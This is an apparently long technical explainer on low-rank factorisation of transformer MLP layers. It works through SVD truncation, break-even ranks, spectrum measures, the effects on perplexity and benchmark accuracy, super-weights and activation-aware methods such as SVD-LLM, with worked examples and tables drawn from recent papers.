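# Low-rank factorisation of transformer MLP layers: compression, interpretability and the effect of rank truncation on capability

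## How does factoring an MLP weight matrix into ranked components work?

Low-rank factorisation approximates a large matrix by the product of two thinner ones, which together contain fewer numbers. Engineers use it to shrink large language models. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, use it to break a model's weights into pieces small enough to study. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers are an obvious place to apply it because they contain most of the weights in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

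### The transformer block and its MLP layer

A transformer represents text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector's length, the model width d, is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with roughly 7 billion parameters. The residual stream passes through a stack of blocks, 32 in Llama 2 7B, each with an attention part and an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. The MLP layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately, using the same weights for every position, and adds its output back to the residual stream.

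Older transformers such as GPT-2 have an MLP with two weight matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down φ(W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position, a vector of width d. The up projection W_up maps it to a wider hidden layer, by convention of width 4d (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Compression Algorithms for Language Models*). The nonlinear function φ acts on each hidden number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The down projection W_down maps the result back to width d.

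Most current models add a third matrix, the gate projection:

MLP(x) = W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each number from the gate scales the matching number from the up projection. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several gated forms with the two-matrix form. He cut the hidden layer from 3,072 to 2,048 numbers so that three matrices would use no more parameters or computation than two. After full training, the gated versions still predicted missing text slightly better, but he offered no explanation for the improvement.

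Attention has four matrices of about d by d, or 4d² parameters in total. A two-matrix MLP with hidden width 4d has 8d², as does a three-matrix gated MLP at two-thirds of that width. Both MLP designs therefore hold about two-thirds of the block's parameters. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the same share as typical for a whole model. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden layer is 11,008 numbers wide, and each block has 135 million parameters in the MLP and 67 million in attention.

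Newer designs raise the MLP's share of the parameters. Many models shrink attention by narrowing two of its four matrices, the key and value projections. By the formula in *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP layers, cutting those two to a quarter of their width reduces attention to 2.5d² parameters and raises the MLP's share of the block to 76%. Mixture-of-experts models raise the share much further by replacing the single MLP with many, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression*, call this the dominant way to scale language models. Their example, Qwen3-235B, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, but all 128 must stay in memory. In the models that *Less is MoE* (2026) covers, removing half of the expert weights removes 43–48% of the model,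 so experts make up about 86–96% of the parameters. Each expert is usually a gated MLP, and the same algebra applies to it.

### Rank, singular values and truncation

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row, so the matrix can be written as uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives u scaled by the dot product of v and x.

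The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂, … have length one and are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. The same is true of the output directions u₁, u₂, …. The sizes σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, and the full list is the spectrum. One term of the sum, a singular value with its two directions, is a component. An m by n matrix has at most min(m, n) components. Truncation to rank r keeps the r leading components and drops the trailing ones. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) uses "higher-order components" for the ones with the smallest singular values, which is easy to misread.

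A two-by-two matrix is enough to see all of this at work. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. Its leading component has (1, 1) as both its input and its output direction, and its trailing component has (1, −1), each scaled to length one. Multiplied out, the two components are

```
3  1     2  2      1  -1
1  3  =  2  2  +  -1   1
```

Truncating to rank one leaves the matrix of four 2s. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared norm of the original is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, which equals 4² + 2², because the squared singular values always add up to the squared norm. The squared norm of the truncated matrix is 16, or 80% of the original's.

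By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the truncated SVD Ŵ has the smallest Frobenius-norm error ‖W − Ŵ‖ among all matrices of rank r or less. The square of this error is the sum of the squared discarded singular values. Truncation also minimises the spectral norm of the error, which measures the most that the error matrix can stretch an input of length one.

The guarantee covers error in the weights, but a model's behaviour depends on the errors in a layer's outputs on the inputs that occur in practice, and on how those errors affect later layers. In the small example, the input (1, 1) gives (4, 4) with or without truncation. The input (1, −1) should give (2, −2), but the truncated matrix gives (0, 0). If the matrix's inputs in a network were mostly along (1, −1), truncation would remove nearly everything the matrix did despite keeping 80% of the squared norm, and it would be better to keep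 the smaller component instead. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *IO-SVD*, criticise plain SVD because it does not account for how the model uses the layer. The usual remedy is activation-aware factorisation, which minimises the error in a layer's outputs on sample text.

### How much memory truncation saves

A dense m by n matrix has mn parameters. To store a truncated one, an engineer folds each singular value into one of its two vectors and keeps two thin matrices, one m by r and the other r by n. Each component costs m + n parameters and the pair costs r(m + n). The model then multiplies by the two thin matrices in turn. Zhao, Zhang and Cannistraci (2025), in *Pivoting Factorization*, count 2r(m + n) arithmetic operations per token for the pair against 2mn for the dense matrix, so memory and arithmetic start to improve at the same point:

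r < mn / (m + n)

Rausch, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *FermiGrad-SVD*, call the right-hand side the breakeven rank. Above it, the "compressed" matrix is bigger than the original.

An MLP matrix in Llama 2 7B measures 4,096 by 11,008 and has about 45.1 million parameters. Each component takes 15,104 parameters to store, so factoring saves memory only when the rank is below about 2,985. That means removing more than 1,111 of the matrix's 4,096 components. To save 20%, only about 2,388 can be kept. The model's attention matrices are square, 4,096 by 4,096, so more than half of their components must be removed before factoring saves any memory.

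| | MLP matrix, 4,096 × 11,008 | Attention matrix, 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters when dense | 45.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Cost of one component | 15,104 | 8,192 |
| Break-even rank | 2,985 (73% of components) | 2,048 (50%) |
| Kept for a 20% saving | 2,388 (58%) | 1,638 (40%) |
| Kept for a 50% saving | 1,492 (36%) | 1,024 (25%) |

So the elongated shape of MLP matrices works in their favour, and in older models with a hidden layer of 4d the break-even point is higher still, at 80% of the components. But a figure like "20% compression" stands for a much deeper cut in the spectrum than it seems to. (The compression ratio is the share of parameters removed. Some papers, including that of Rausch and colleagues, quote the share kept.)

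Whether such a cut is acceptable depends on how fast the singular values fall. In their survey, Park and colleagues justify low-rank approximation on the grounds that a few singular values dominate language models' weight matrices. Tian, Solgi and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic, writing in *FLAT-LLM* that weights from ordinary pretraining are often nearly full-rank and hard to compress. Both can be true, because singular values can fall steeply at first and still have a long tail that never reaches zero. But the tail matters a good deal when a 20% saving in parameters requires removing 42% of the components.

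### Why each matrix needs its own factorisation

The standard approach is to factor the up, gate and down projections one at a time, because no single matrix describes the layer. Without the nonlinear function φ, a two-matrix MLP could be stored without loss as the product W_down W_up, a single, smaller d by d matrix. But φ acts on each hidden number separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes, and rotating the hidden vector before φ and back afterwards changes the result. In a gated MLP, the entry-by-entry multiplication would prevent merging the matrices even without φ.

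The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem applies to each of the layer's three matrices separately, so truncating each one optimally need not give the best approximation of the whole layer. Cao and colleagues derive an upper bound on a gated expert's output error from the errors in its weights. Small enough weight errors are therefore harmless, but the bound is little help in deciding which components to keep when the errors are large.

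Attention has no nonlinearity between its value and output matrices, so Tian and colleagues compress the two as a pair and absorb the extra factors into the matrices. The MLP has the nonlinearity φ between its matrices, so they had to choose which hidden units to keep instead. This works because deleting a hidden unit before φ has the same effect as deleting it afterwards, which is not true of deleting an arbitrary direction.

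### Measuring what a compressed model has lost

The most common yardstick is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token on some text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among five tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction.

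Plain SVD can greatly raise a model's perplexity even though, by the theorem, no other factorisation at the same ranks has smaller errors in the weights. Abbasi and colleagues report perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after plain SVD removed 20% of the parameters. The perplexity of LLaMA-13B rose from 5.09 to 946. That of OPT-6.7B, an older model with two matrices per MLP, rose from 10.86 to 66,275, which is worse than guessing evenly across its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

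Benchmark accuracy, the other measure, is the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. Two common tests are MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. A model whose score falls to that level has lost all the ability the test measures, even though the loss may look partial. GSM8K has school mathematics problems that need a numerical answer, so guessing scores about zero.

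Perplexity and accuracy do not always change together. When Sharma and colleagues truncated an MLP matrix in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, perplexity got slightly worse (4.8 to 5.0) but accuracy on factual questions improved. Rausch and colleagues find that perplexity rises sharply under heavy compression and recovers after a few steps of retraining, whereas MMLU accuracy is hard to recover with limited retraining. They therefore give more weight to benchmarks, which seems right for judging what a compressed model can still do.

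Plain SVD needs only the weights. Most better methods also need calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model before compression to measure its activations (the numbers passing between layers) or its gradients. Abbasi and colleagues use a typical sample, 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, or about half a million tokens. The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of method. Rausch and colleagues removed 10% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an activation-aware method with uniform ranks. The intact model scored 75.9% on GSM8K. The compressed model scored 30.9% when calibrated on Tulu, a set of instructions and answers, but only 3.6% when calibrated on the training questions of MMLU. On MMLU itself, the two compressed versions were only about a point apart.

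A compression method also looks better when it is tested on the same kind of text it was calibrated on. In the comparison by Abbasi and colleagues, the SVD-LLM method, calibrated on WikiText-2, removed 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters. Perplexity rose 40% on WikiText-2, from 5.68 to 7.94, but more than doubled on C4, a corpus of web pages, from 7.34 to 15.84.

### Saving memory and finding meaningful parts

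Saving memory depends only on the product of the two thin matrices, A and B, but interpreting the components depends on the individual columns of A and rows of B. For any invertible r by r matrix Q, (AQ)(Q⁻¹B) equals AB, so the model behaves identically although those columns and rows may look completely different. Zhao and colleagues use this freedom to save more memory. Instead of singular vectors, their method stores r of the truncated matrix's own rows and writes every other row as a combination of those. The 2,388 components from the Llama 2 7B example, which take 80% of the dense matrix's memory as SVD factors, would take about 67% in this form, with no error beyond that of the truncation.

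Interpreting the factors requires specific directions, which are not determined if Q can be chosen freely. Tarasov and colleagues note that the factors of the Tucker decomposition, a relative of the SVD for arrays with more than two dimensions, are not directly interpretable because they are not unique. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, explains that the SVD's factors, by contrast, are unique up to flips of sign, as long as no two singular values are equal.

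That uniqueness comes from requiring the directions to be orthogonal, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to learn orthogonal directions. Suppose a network's weight matrix again has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the network uses the two input axes for two separate features. The first feature produces the output (3, 1) and the second produces (1, 3). These outputs are not at right angles, so the SVD cannot return them as components. Instead, it returns one component for the sum of the two features and another for their difference. This factorisation is mathematically correct, but its components are not the features the network uses. Such mismatches are unavoidable under superposition, in which a network stores more features than a space has dimensions.

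Good compression is therefore weak evidence that the surviving components mean anything. Nor does a matrix with interpretable components necessarily compress well. A matrix could consist of 4,096 components of nearly equal size, each with a clear meaning. A researcher could interpret every component, but truncating the matrix to save 20% of its memory would remove about 1,700 of them, along with the abilities they support.

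## How does a language model degrade as components are removed?

Truncation would barely degrade a model if its trained MLP matrices were close to low rank, with a few large singular values and the rest near zero. Researchers test for this by measuring how concentrated the spectrum is rather than by computing exact rank, because noise alone can make a trained matrix full rank (*Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, 2026).

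### Are trained MLP matrices close to low rank?

The simplest measure is retained energy, the kept components' share of the squared Frobenius norm:

retained energy at rank r = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

A researcher can fix a share, such as 90%, and count the components needed to reach it. Effective rank needs no such cut-off. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, like probabilities. The effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

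effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A matrix with 100 equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of 100, which falls towards 1 as a single value dominates. Stable rank, a cruder related measure, is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value.

The measures can give different results for the same matrix. The two-by-two example with singular values 4 and 2 has 80% of its energy in the leading component, but its effective rank is about 1.9 and its stable rank is 1.25. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses "effective rank" differently, to mean the number of components that hold 99% of the energy.

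Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer the entropy-based effective rank because it predicted how far they could truncate the matrices. In a small LLaMA-style model, cutting the matrices to their effective rank preserved quality, and cutting further degraded it sharply. Stable rank did not predict this threshold, because it can stay near one while the model still uses many smaller components. But they had trained the model with a penalty that pushes small singular values towards zero, so the threshold may not apply to models trained in the usual way.

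The MLP matrices of ordinary models are far from low rank. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, plotted the 100 smallest singular values of the up and down projections in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and the vast majority were well away from zero. They find this plausible because training data is very complex and a low-rank matrix would waste capacity. Each of these matrices has 768 components, and because the hidden layer is four times the model width, storing a matrix as two factors saves memory only after at least 154 components are removed. Removing all 100 of the plotted components from each matrix and storing the factors would therefore make the model larger.

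*SMoA* (2026), drawing on measurements by Staats and colleagues, describes the spectra of pretrained transformers as long-tailed, with no sudden drop to zero. Training may not concentrate them much, at least in attention. In the 12-layer model studied in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, about 590 components held 99% of an attention matrix's energy at random initialisation, and 550–575 still did after 30,000 training steps.

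Truncation saves little memory when a matrix's singular values decay slowly, because many components are needed to retain most of its energy. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) fitted a power law, σᵢ ∝ i^(−α), to the singular values of the MLP experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. With a layer's experts stacked into one matrix along their shared inputs, α was between 0.13 and 0.40. If a matrix of Llama 2 7B's MLP shape had α = 0.2, the 58% of components that fit in 80% of its original memory would hold only 72% of its energy. Retaining 90% of the energy would take 84% of the components, but the factors use more memory than the original matrix once more than 73% are kept.

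Concentration also varies with depth. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eleven GPT-2-style models in several languages and finds that effective rank drops in the last few layers. The norm of the down projection rises almost linearly with depth. The lower effective rank should make the late matrices easier to approximate in relative terms, but the same relative error is a larger absolute error in a matrix with a larger norm.

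### Low-rank activations and full-rank weights

The activations that pass through these matrices are concentrated in far fewer directions than the matrices themselves. In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the energy in DeiT-B, a transformer image classifier, and found that the outputs of its up projections needed fewer than the inputs or the weights. Later papers extend the finding to language models. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes mainstream models as having high-rank weights and low-rank features (activations), and *Lillama* (2024) also finds that activations are more low-rank than weights.

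A layer's output is Wx, so if the inputs x mostly lie along a few directions, the outputs do too, whatever the rank of W. The matrix can therefore have thousands of sizeable components that contribute little to the output on ordinary text.

Yu and Wu run sample data through a layer and find the k directions along which its outputs vary most. They make these directions the columns of a matrix U and replace the layer's weight matrix W with the pair U and UᵀW. They also add a constant vector equal to the average of the dropped part of the output. The pair takes the same memory as a rank-k SVD of W.

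Before compression, a 247-million-parameter language model had a perplexity of 18.66 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each method removed 20% of the model's parameters. Plain SVD, with half of each matrix's components kept, raised perplexity to 29.76. Keeping half of the output directions instead raised it only to 22.55, and choosing a separate rank for each layer lowered that slightly, to 22.34. Plain SVD with those same layer-by-layer ranks raised perplexity to 122.41. A layer whose outputs need few directions can still have a weight matrix with singular values of similar size, so cutting the weights to a rank that suits the outputs can discard much of the matrix.

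Truncating by output directions depends on the sample text used to choose which directions to keep. A direction along which the outputs hardly vary on Wikipedia might matter for computer code.

### From one matrix to half the model

Truncating a single matrix can do little damage, as in the GPT-J example of Sharma and colleagues, but the effect depends heavily on where the matrix is. Zagitov and colleagues compressed Llama 2 7B one layer at a time, leaving the other 31 intact. For plain truncation of an MLP, they kept rank 1,024, a quarter of the components. This left about a third of the layer's MLP parameters and reduced the model's parameter count by 1.3%, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors).

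The earliest layers were by far the most fragile, with very large jumps in perplexity for some methods. Near layer 1, decomposing a layer did more harm than deleting it. A deleted layer adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas a badly approximated one may add something large and wrong. The middle layers were the most tolerant. The damage from compressing MLPs grew again towards the end of the model, even though the late layers of the GPT-2-style models had concentrated spectra. Compressing attention usually did less harm than compressing MLPs, but also saved less.

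In *Surgical Feature-Space Decomposition of LLMs* (ACL 2024), Chavan, Lele and Gupta truncated many layers at once, mainly in LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B. To remove 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters, they compressed every matrix in the last 12 of its 32 blocks to 46% of its size, which leaves about a third of the components in an MLP matrix and under a quarter in an attention matrix. To remove 50%, they compressed the last 24 blocks to 33%. They left the early blocks alone to avoid instability. They call plain SVD "weight space" and use "feature space" for projecting onto the leading output directions, much as Yu and Wu did. They also ran LLM-Pruner, which deletes whole structures from the network. None of the compressed models were retrained. The intact model averaged 69.6% on six tests of reading and common sense.

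| Average accuracy, LLaMA-7B | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight space (plain SVD) | 50.4% | 41.1% |
| Feature space | 64.7% | 47.3% |
| LLM-Pruner | 59.5% | 43.6% |

The model's average score of 41.1% is close to what it would get by guessing. It scored 27.9% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and 48.5% on WinoGrande, which has two. Its best score, 62.1% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, is about what a model would get by always answering yes.

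Feature space has a large advantage over plain SVD. The comparison is somewhat favourable to it, though, because the calibration data came from the training portions of the same six tests, while plain SVD uses no data.

The "surgical" part of the method is a search for ranks. Starting from the last layer, it tries sizes from 10% to 90% and takes the smallest that keeps performance above a set level. When the search used WikiText-2 perplexity to measure performance, LLaMA-7B averaged 65.4% with 20% of the model removed, less than a point above the version with uniform ranks in the last 12 blocks. When it used a single task instead, light compression sometimes raised the score on that task above the original model's. The query, key and value matrices of attention shrank more than the MLP matrices did, but attention's output matrix was left uncompressed almost half the time. Both studies therefore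 found MLP layers, which make up much of the model, harder to compress than most of attention.

Chavan and colleagues also compared individual answers before and after compression. Far more answers changed than the difference in accuracy would suggest, so compression had corrected some wrong answers as well as introducing new errors. They interpret this as evidence that compression recovers hidden knowledge while unlearning other knowledge. However, small random disturbances could also flip answers in both directions whenever a model is nearly undecided. Chavan and colleagues also report less social bias in the compressed models. That may be a real benefit, but a model that has become worse at telling sentences apart will also show weaker preferences for stereotyped ones.

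### How errors build up from block to block

Removing 20% of the parameters throughout a model by plain SVD can be catastrophic, as it was for LLaMA-13B. The residual stream helps explain why many modest errors can do so much damage together. Let xₗ be the residual stream entering block l in the original model and fₗ(xₗ) what the block adds to it. Hats mark the same things in the compressed model, and eₗ = x̂ₗ − xₗ is the error so far. Then

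eₗ₊₁ = eₗ + [fₗ(x̂ₗ) − fₗ(xₗ)] + [f̂ₗ(x̂ₗ) − fₗ(x̂ₗ)]

The first term is the error already in the block's input, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The second is the change this error causes in the original block's output, and the third is the new error from compressing the block. A method that fits each layer separately on the original model's activations controls only the third term, and only for the original inputs, which the compressed model no longer reproduces exactly. Yu and Wu addressed the accumulated error by briefly retraining the whole compressed model to match the original's final activations. After 1,000 updates, the perplexity of their plain-SVD model had fallen from 29.76 to 20.24.

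Zagitov and colleagues tracked how damage builds up by compressing one more consecutive block at a time, from block 14 to 20 in GPT-J 6B and from block 16 to 23 in Llama 2 7B. These middle-to-late blocks tolerate compression best. In GPT-J, plain truncation of the MLP layers saved up to about 14%, more than any other matrix method in the comparison, but raised perplexity by about 8 points. Methods that used calibration data or some training did much less damage at the smaller savings they reached.

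They then asked whether tensor formats could do better. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and tensor decompositions extend low rank beyond matrices. For MLP matrices they used the tensor train, which splits the row and column indices into twelve pairs of shorter indices and represents each entry as a product of twelve small matrices, one selected by each pair. With the inner dimensions capped at 64, an MLP layer of Llama 2 7B shrinks about 400-fold, which saves 2.0% of the model per layer. Truncation to rank 1,024 already removes about two-thirds of the layer and saves 1.3% of the model.

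| MLP layers in tensor-train form | GPT-J 6B: saved | GPT-J 6B: C4 perplexity | Llama 2 7B: saved | Llama 2 7B: C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.7 | 0% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 12.4 | 2.0% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 6.9% | 15.5 | 6.1% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 21.5 | 10.2% | 11.0 |
| 7 | 16.0% | 28.3 | 14.3% | 14.1 |

The damage grows faster than the number of compressed layers. In GPT-J, the first compressed MLP adds about 0.05 to the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and the fourth adds about 0.16, after which the increments level off. Part of this growth may occur because the later blocks are more sensitive. An experiment that always compresses blocks in the same order cannot separate that sensitivity from the accumulated effect of compressing several blocks.

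Zagitov and colleagues compared the residual stream after the last compressed block with the original model's at the same point, measuring the average angle between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths. In models with low perplexity, the vectors stayed close to the original's on both measures, while in models with high perplexity they had rotated, shrunk, or both. With seven MLP layers of Llama 2 7B in tensor-train form, the average angle was 37 degrees and the length had fallen to 76% of the original's.

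The paper concludes that compression degrades a model by distorting the geometry of the residual stream, but in its repair experiment perplexity improved while the distortion grew. The experiment added low-rank matrices (LoRA adapters of rank 16) to the compressed models and trained them for 100 steps on WikiText-2. For the seven-layer Llama model, C4 perplexity fell from 14.1 to 12.2, while the angle between the compressed and original residual stream vectors grew from 37 to 41 degrees. In GPT-J with five whole blocks in tensor-train form, perplexity fell from 30.2 to 20.3, while the angle grew from 28 to 31 degrees and the vectors became slightly shorter still. Drift from the original is therefore a useful sign of degradation in compressed models that haven't been repaired, but some directions of drift must matter much more than others.

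### Why tensor formats did worse than matrices

At similar savings, tensor-train decomposition of the MLPs degraded the model more than plain rank truncation. In GPT-J it raised C4 perplexity by nearly 13 points for a saving of 13.8%. When attention was compressed too, at a total saving of about 17%, truncating the MLPs to rank 1,024 and applying a Tucker decomposition to attention gave a perplexity of about 19, while versions with tensor-train MLPs exceeded 28. Applying Tucker to attention alone did less damage but saved only about 1% per block.

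On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Tucker decomposition of the stacked expert matrices did substantially worse than MoBE, a method that builds each expert's matrix from a set of shared ones. Mixture-of-experts models had looked like a better case for the decomposition because a layer's experts form a natural stack of matrices. On GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer, merging the experts into 20 shared directions and using the saved memory for higher ranks elsewhere was worse on every benchmark than keeping all 32 distinct.

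Zagitov and colleagues trace the failures to the choice of error measure. Truncated SVD has the smallest possible error in both the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm. Reshaping a matrix into a tensor preserves the Frobenius norm but not the spectral norm, so a tensor format that is near-optimal in Frobenius norm can still badly distort the response to particular inputs. In the worst case, its spectral error for an m × n matrix is √min(m, n) times that of the best matrix approximation, or 64 times for Llama 2 7B. The gap can be large when the singular values fall slowly, as they do in the Qwen3 experts, though the researchers acknowledge that the real gap may be smaller than the bound. This is a reasonable explanation of why tensor formats do worse than matrix ones, but it cannot explain why truncated SVD also damages the model, because truncated SVD is already optimal in both norms.

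Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, performed better than all the other methods. Simple rounding to 4 or 8 bits in the same parts of GPT-J saved up to about 18% of the model's bits with no perceptible rise in perplexity.

### Do single critical weights rule out truncation?

The paper's most striking evidence against plain truncation concerns super-weights, which are individual weights that can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude when just one is set to zero. Llama 2 7B has one in the down projection of layer 1, at row 2,533 and column 7,890. It helps create an extremely large activation that persists through later layers. A super-weight need not be the largest entry in its matrix and contributes almost nothing to the Frobenius norm, so truncation won't necessarily preserve it.

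Zagitov and colleagues tested how many components are needed to restore critical weights. They first applied HASSLE-free, which stores selected entries exactly and approximates the rest at low rank, and found that it recovered 95% of the original activation magnitude. They treated the selected entries as the critical weights, then truncated the original matrix at increasing ranks and checked which of these entries had returned to their proper values. Restoring the super-weight alone required a rank of at least 1,500, and restoring all the critical weights required nearly all 4,096 components.

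As a control, they repeated the test on the down projection of layer 17, which has no known super-weight. The largest entries returned fairly smoothly as the rank rose, but the entries that mattered most when weighted by activations did not fully return until the rank was close to full. They conclude that the problem lies in the structure of weight matrices generally and that naive truncation is "inherently inadequate" for compressing language models.

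The super-weight result identifies a real danger, because an error in an entry responsible for a huge activation goes straight into the residual stream. The severe damage from compressing early layers is consistent with this. But a rank of 1,500 in a matrix of this shape takes almost exactly half the dense matrix's memory, so the super-weight would survive any milder compression. An engineer can also protect it easily by storing that one number separately.

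The argument from the full list of critical weights is weaker, because a truncated matrix can differ from the original in every entry and still produce the right outputs. In the two-by-two example, truncation to rank one changes all four entries, yet the output for the input (1, 1) stays exactly the same. Errors in separate entries can cancel in the sum that produces each output, and when a layer's inputs are concentrated in a few directions, only errors along those directions matter. Testing entries one at a time misses both effects, so a fair test would compare the layer's outputs, or the model's loss, at each rank.

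The control layer counts against the conclusion, because the difficulty of restoring its entries did not predict the damage from approximating it. Entries in layer 17 were as hard to restore as those in layer 1, but very rough approximations there do little damage. When Zagitov and colleagues put the MLPs of blocks 16 and 17 into tensor-train form, shrinking them about 400-fold, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 5.12 to 5.88. This may be because the model depends little on those layers.

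Another of their experiments tested the idea more directly by storing a few dozen entries of each MLP matrix exactly (between one in two million and one in a million) and compressing the rest with the tensor train. This substantially reduced the damage in GPT-J but made almost no difference in Llama 2 7B, so the damage in Llama 2 7B did not come mainly from errors in a few critical entries.

Plain truncation is still a poor way to compress a model, but the loss in perplexity and accuracy is better evidence of that. The word "inherently" is too strong, because a short retraining on 4,000 sentences reversed most of the rise in perplexity in Yu and Wu's truncated model. That would be surprising if the leading components had kept little of what the layers do.

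## How can components be ranked by their effect on real inputs?

Plain SVD ranks components by their effect on input vectors of length one, but a language model's real inputs are much larger along some directions than others.

The matrix W = diag(3, 1) multiplies the first input number by 3 and the second by 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If the two inputs vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 respectively, truncating to rank one by plain SVD keeps the first direction and drops the second, which gives a mean squared output error of (1 × 10)² = 100. Dropping the first direction instead would give an error of only (3 × 0.1)² = 0.09.

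### Minimising the error in the outputs

Activation-aware factorisation measures the error on calibration data. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the layer's input vectors, one per calibration token. The layer's outputs are then WX, and the aim is to find the rank-r matrix W′ that minimises ‖(W − W′)X‖. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) solves this by changing coordinates so that the ordinary SVD gives the solution.

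The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix M equals trace(MMᵀ), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. So

‖(W − W′)X‖² = trace((W − W′) XXᵀ (W − W′)ᵀ)

The calibration data enters only through XXᵀ, which records how large each input number tends to be and how pairs of them vary together. For an up projection in Llama 2 7B, XXᵀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix however many tokens the sample has. The next step is to factor it as SSᵀ, where S is square. (A standard routine, the Cholesky decomposition, gives a triangular S.) Substituting this into the formula gives

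‖(W − W′)X‖ = ‖WS − W′S‖

If S has an inverse, W′S has the same rank as W′, so the problem is now to find the rank-r matrix closest to WS. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, that is the truncated SVD of WS. Multiplying by the inverse of S turns it back into a weight matrix:

W′ = (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ) S⁻¹

The singular values and directions here are those of WS, not W. The factorisation takes no extra memory, because S⁻¹ is multiplied into the second of the two thin matrices.

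Each singular value of WS is exactly the output error from dropping its component. Dropping component i changes the outputs by σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀS⁻¹X, and the squared norm of that change is

σᵢ² trace(uᵢvᵢᵀ S⁻¹XXᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀ vᵢuᵢᵀ) = σᵢ² trace(uᵢvᵢᵀvᵢuᵢᵀ) = σᵢ²

The first equality holds because XXᵀ = SSᵀ, so the factors of S cancel and leave the identity matrix. The second holds because uᵢ and vᵢ have length one. When several components are dropped, the cross terms contain vᵢᵀvⱼ, which is zero when i ≠ j, so the squared errors add. Dropping the components with the smallest singular values of WS therefore always gives the smallest total error for the number dropped.

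In the example, dividing XXᵀ by the number of tokens gives diag(0.01, 100), so S = diag(0.1, 10) and WS = diag(0.3, 10). The second direction now ranks first. Dropping the component of size 0.3 gives an average squared output error of 0.3² = 0.09 per token, and multiplying the truncated matrix by S⁻¹ on the right gives W′ = diag(0, 1).

The same solution can be written without S. Truncating WS to its leading components projects it onto the output directions u₁ to uᵣ, so W′ = UᵣUᵣᵀW, where the columns of Uᵣ are those directions. The outputs WX are largest along these directions, so this is essentially the projection that Yu and Wu used, except that they also corrected for the average output.

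### When the inputs hardly vary in some directions

The derivation requires S to have an inverse, but activations in trained transformers lie mostly in relatively few directions, so XXᵀ can be nearly singular (close to having no inverse). If the calibration sample has fewer tokens than the input has dimensions, XXᵀ is always singular. In either case, the Cholesky routine may fail or return an S whose inverse has very large entries, which amplify rounding errors.

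Forming XXᵀ makes the rounding problem worse because it squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of X. A ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million, which exceeds the roughly seven digits of precision in 32-bit arithmetic. *COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) shows that this can degrade the approximation, and replaces the usual formula with stable decompositions that don't require forming or inverting XXᵀ.

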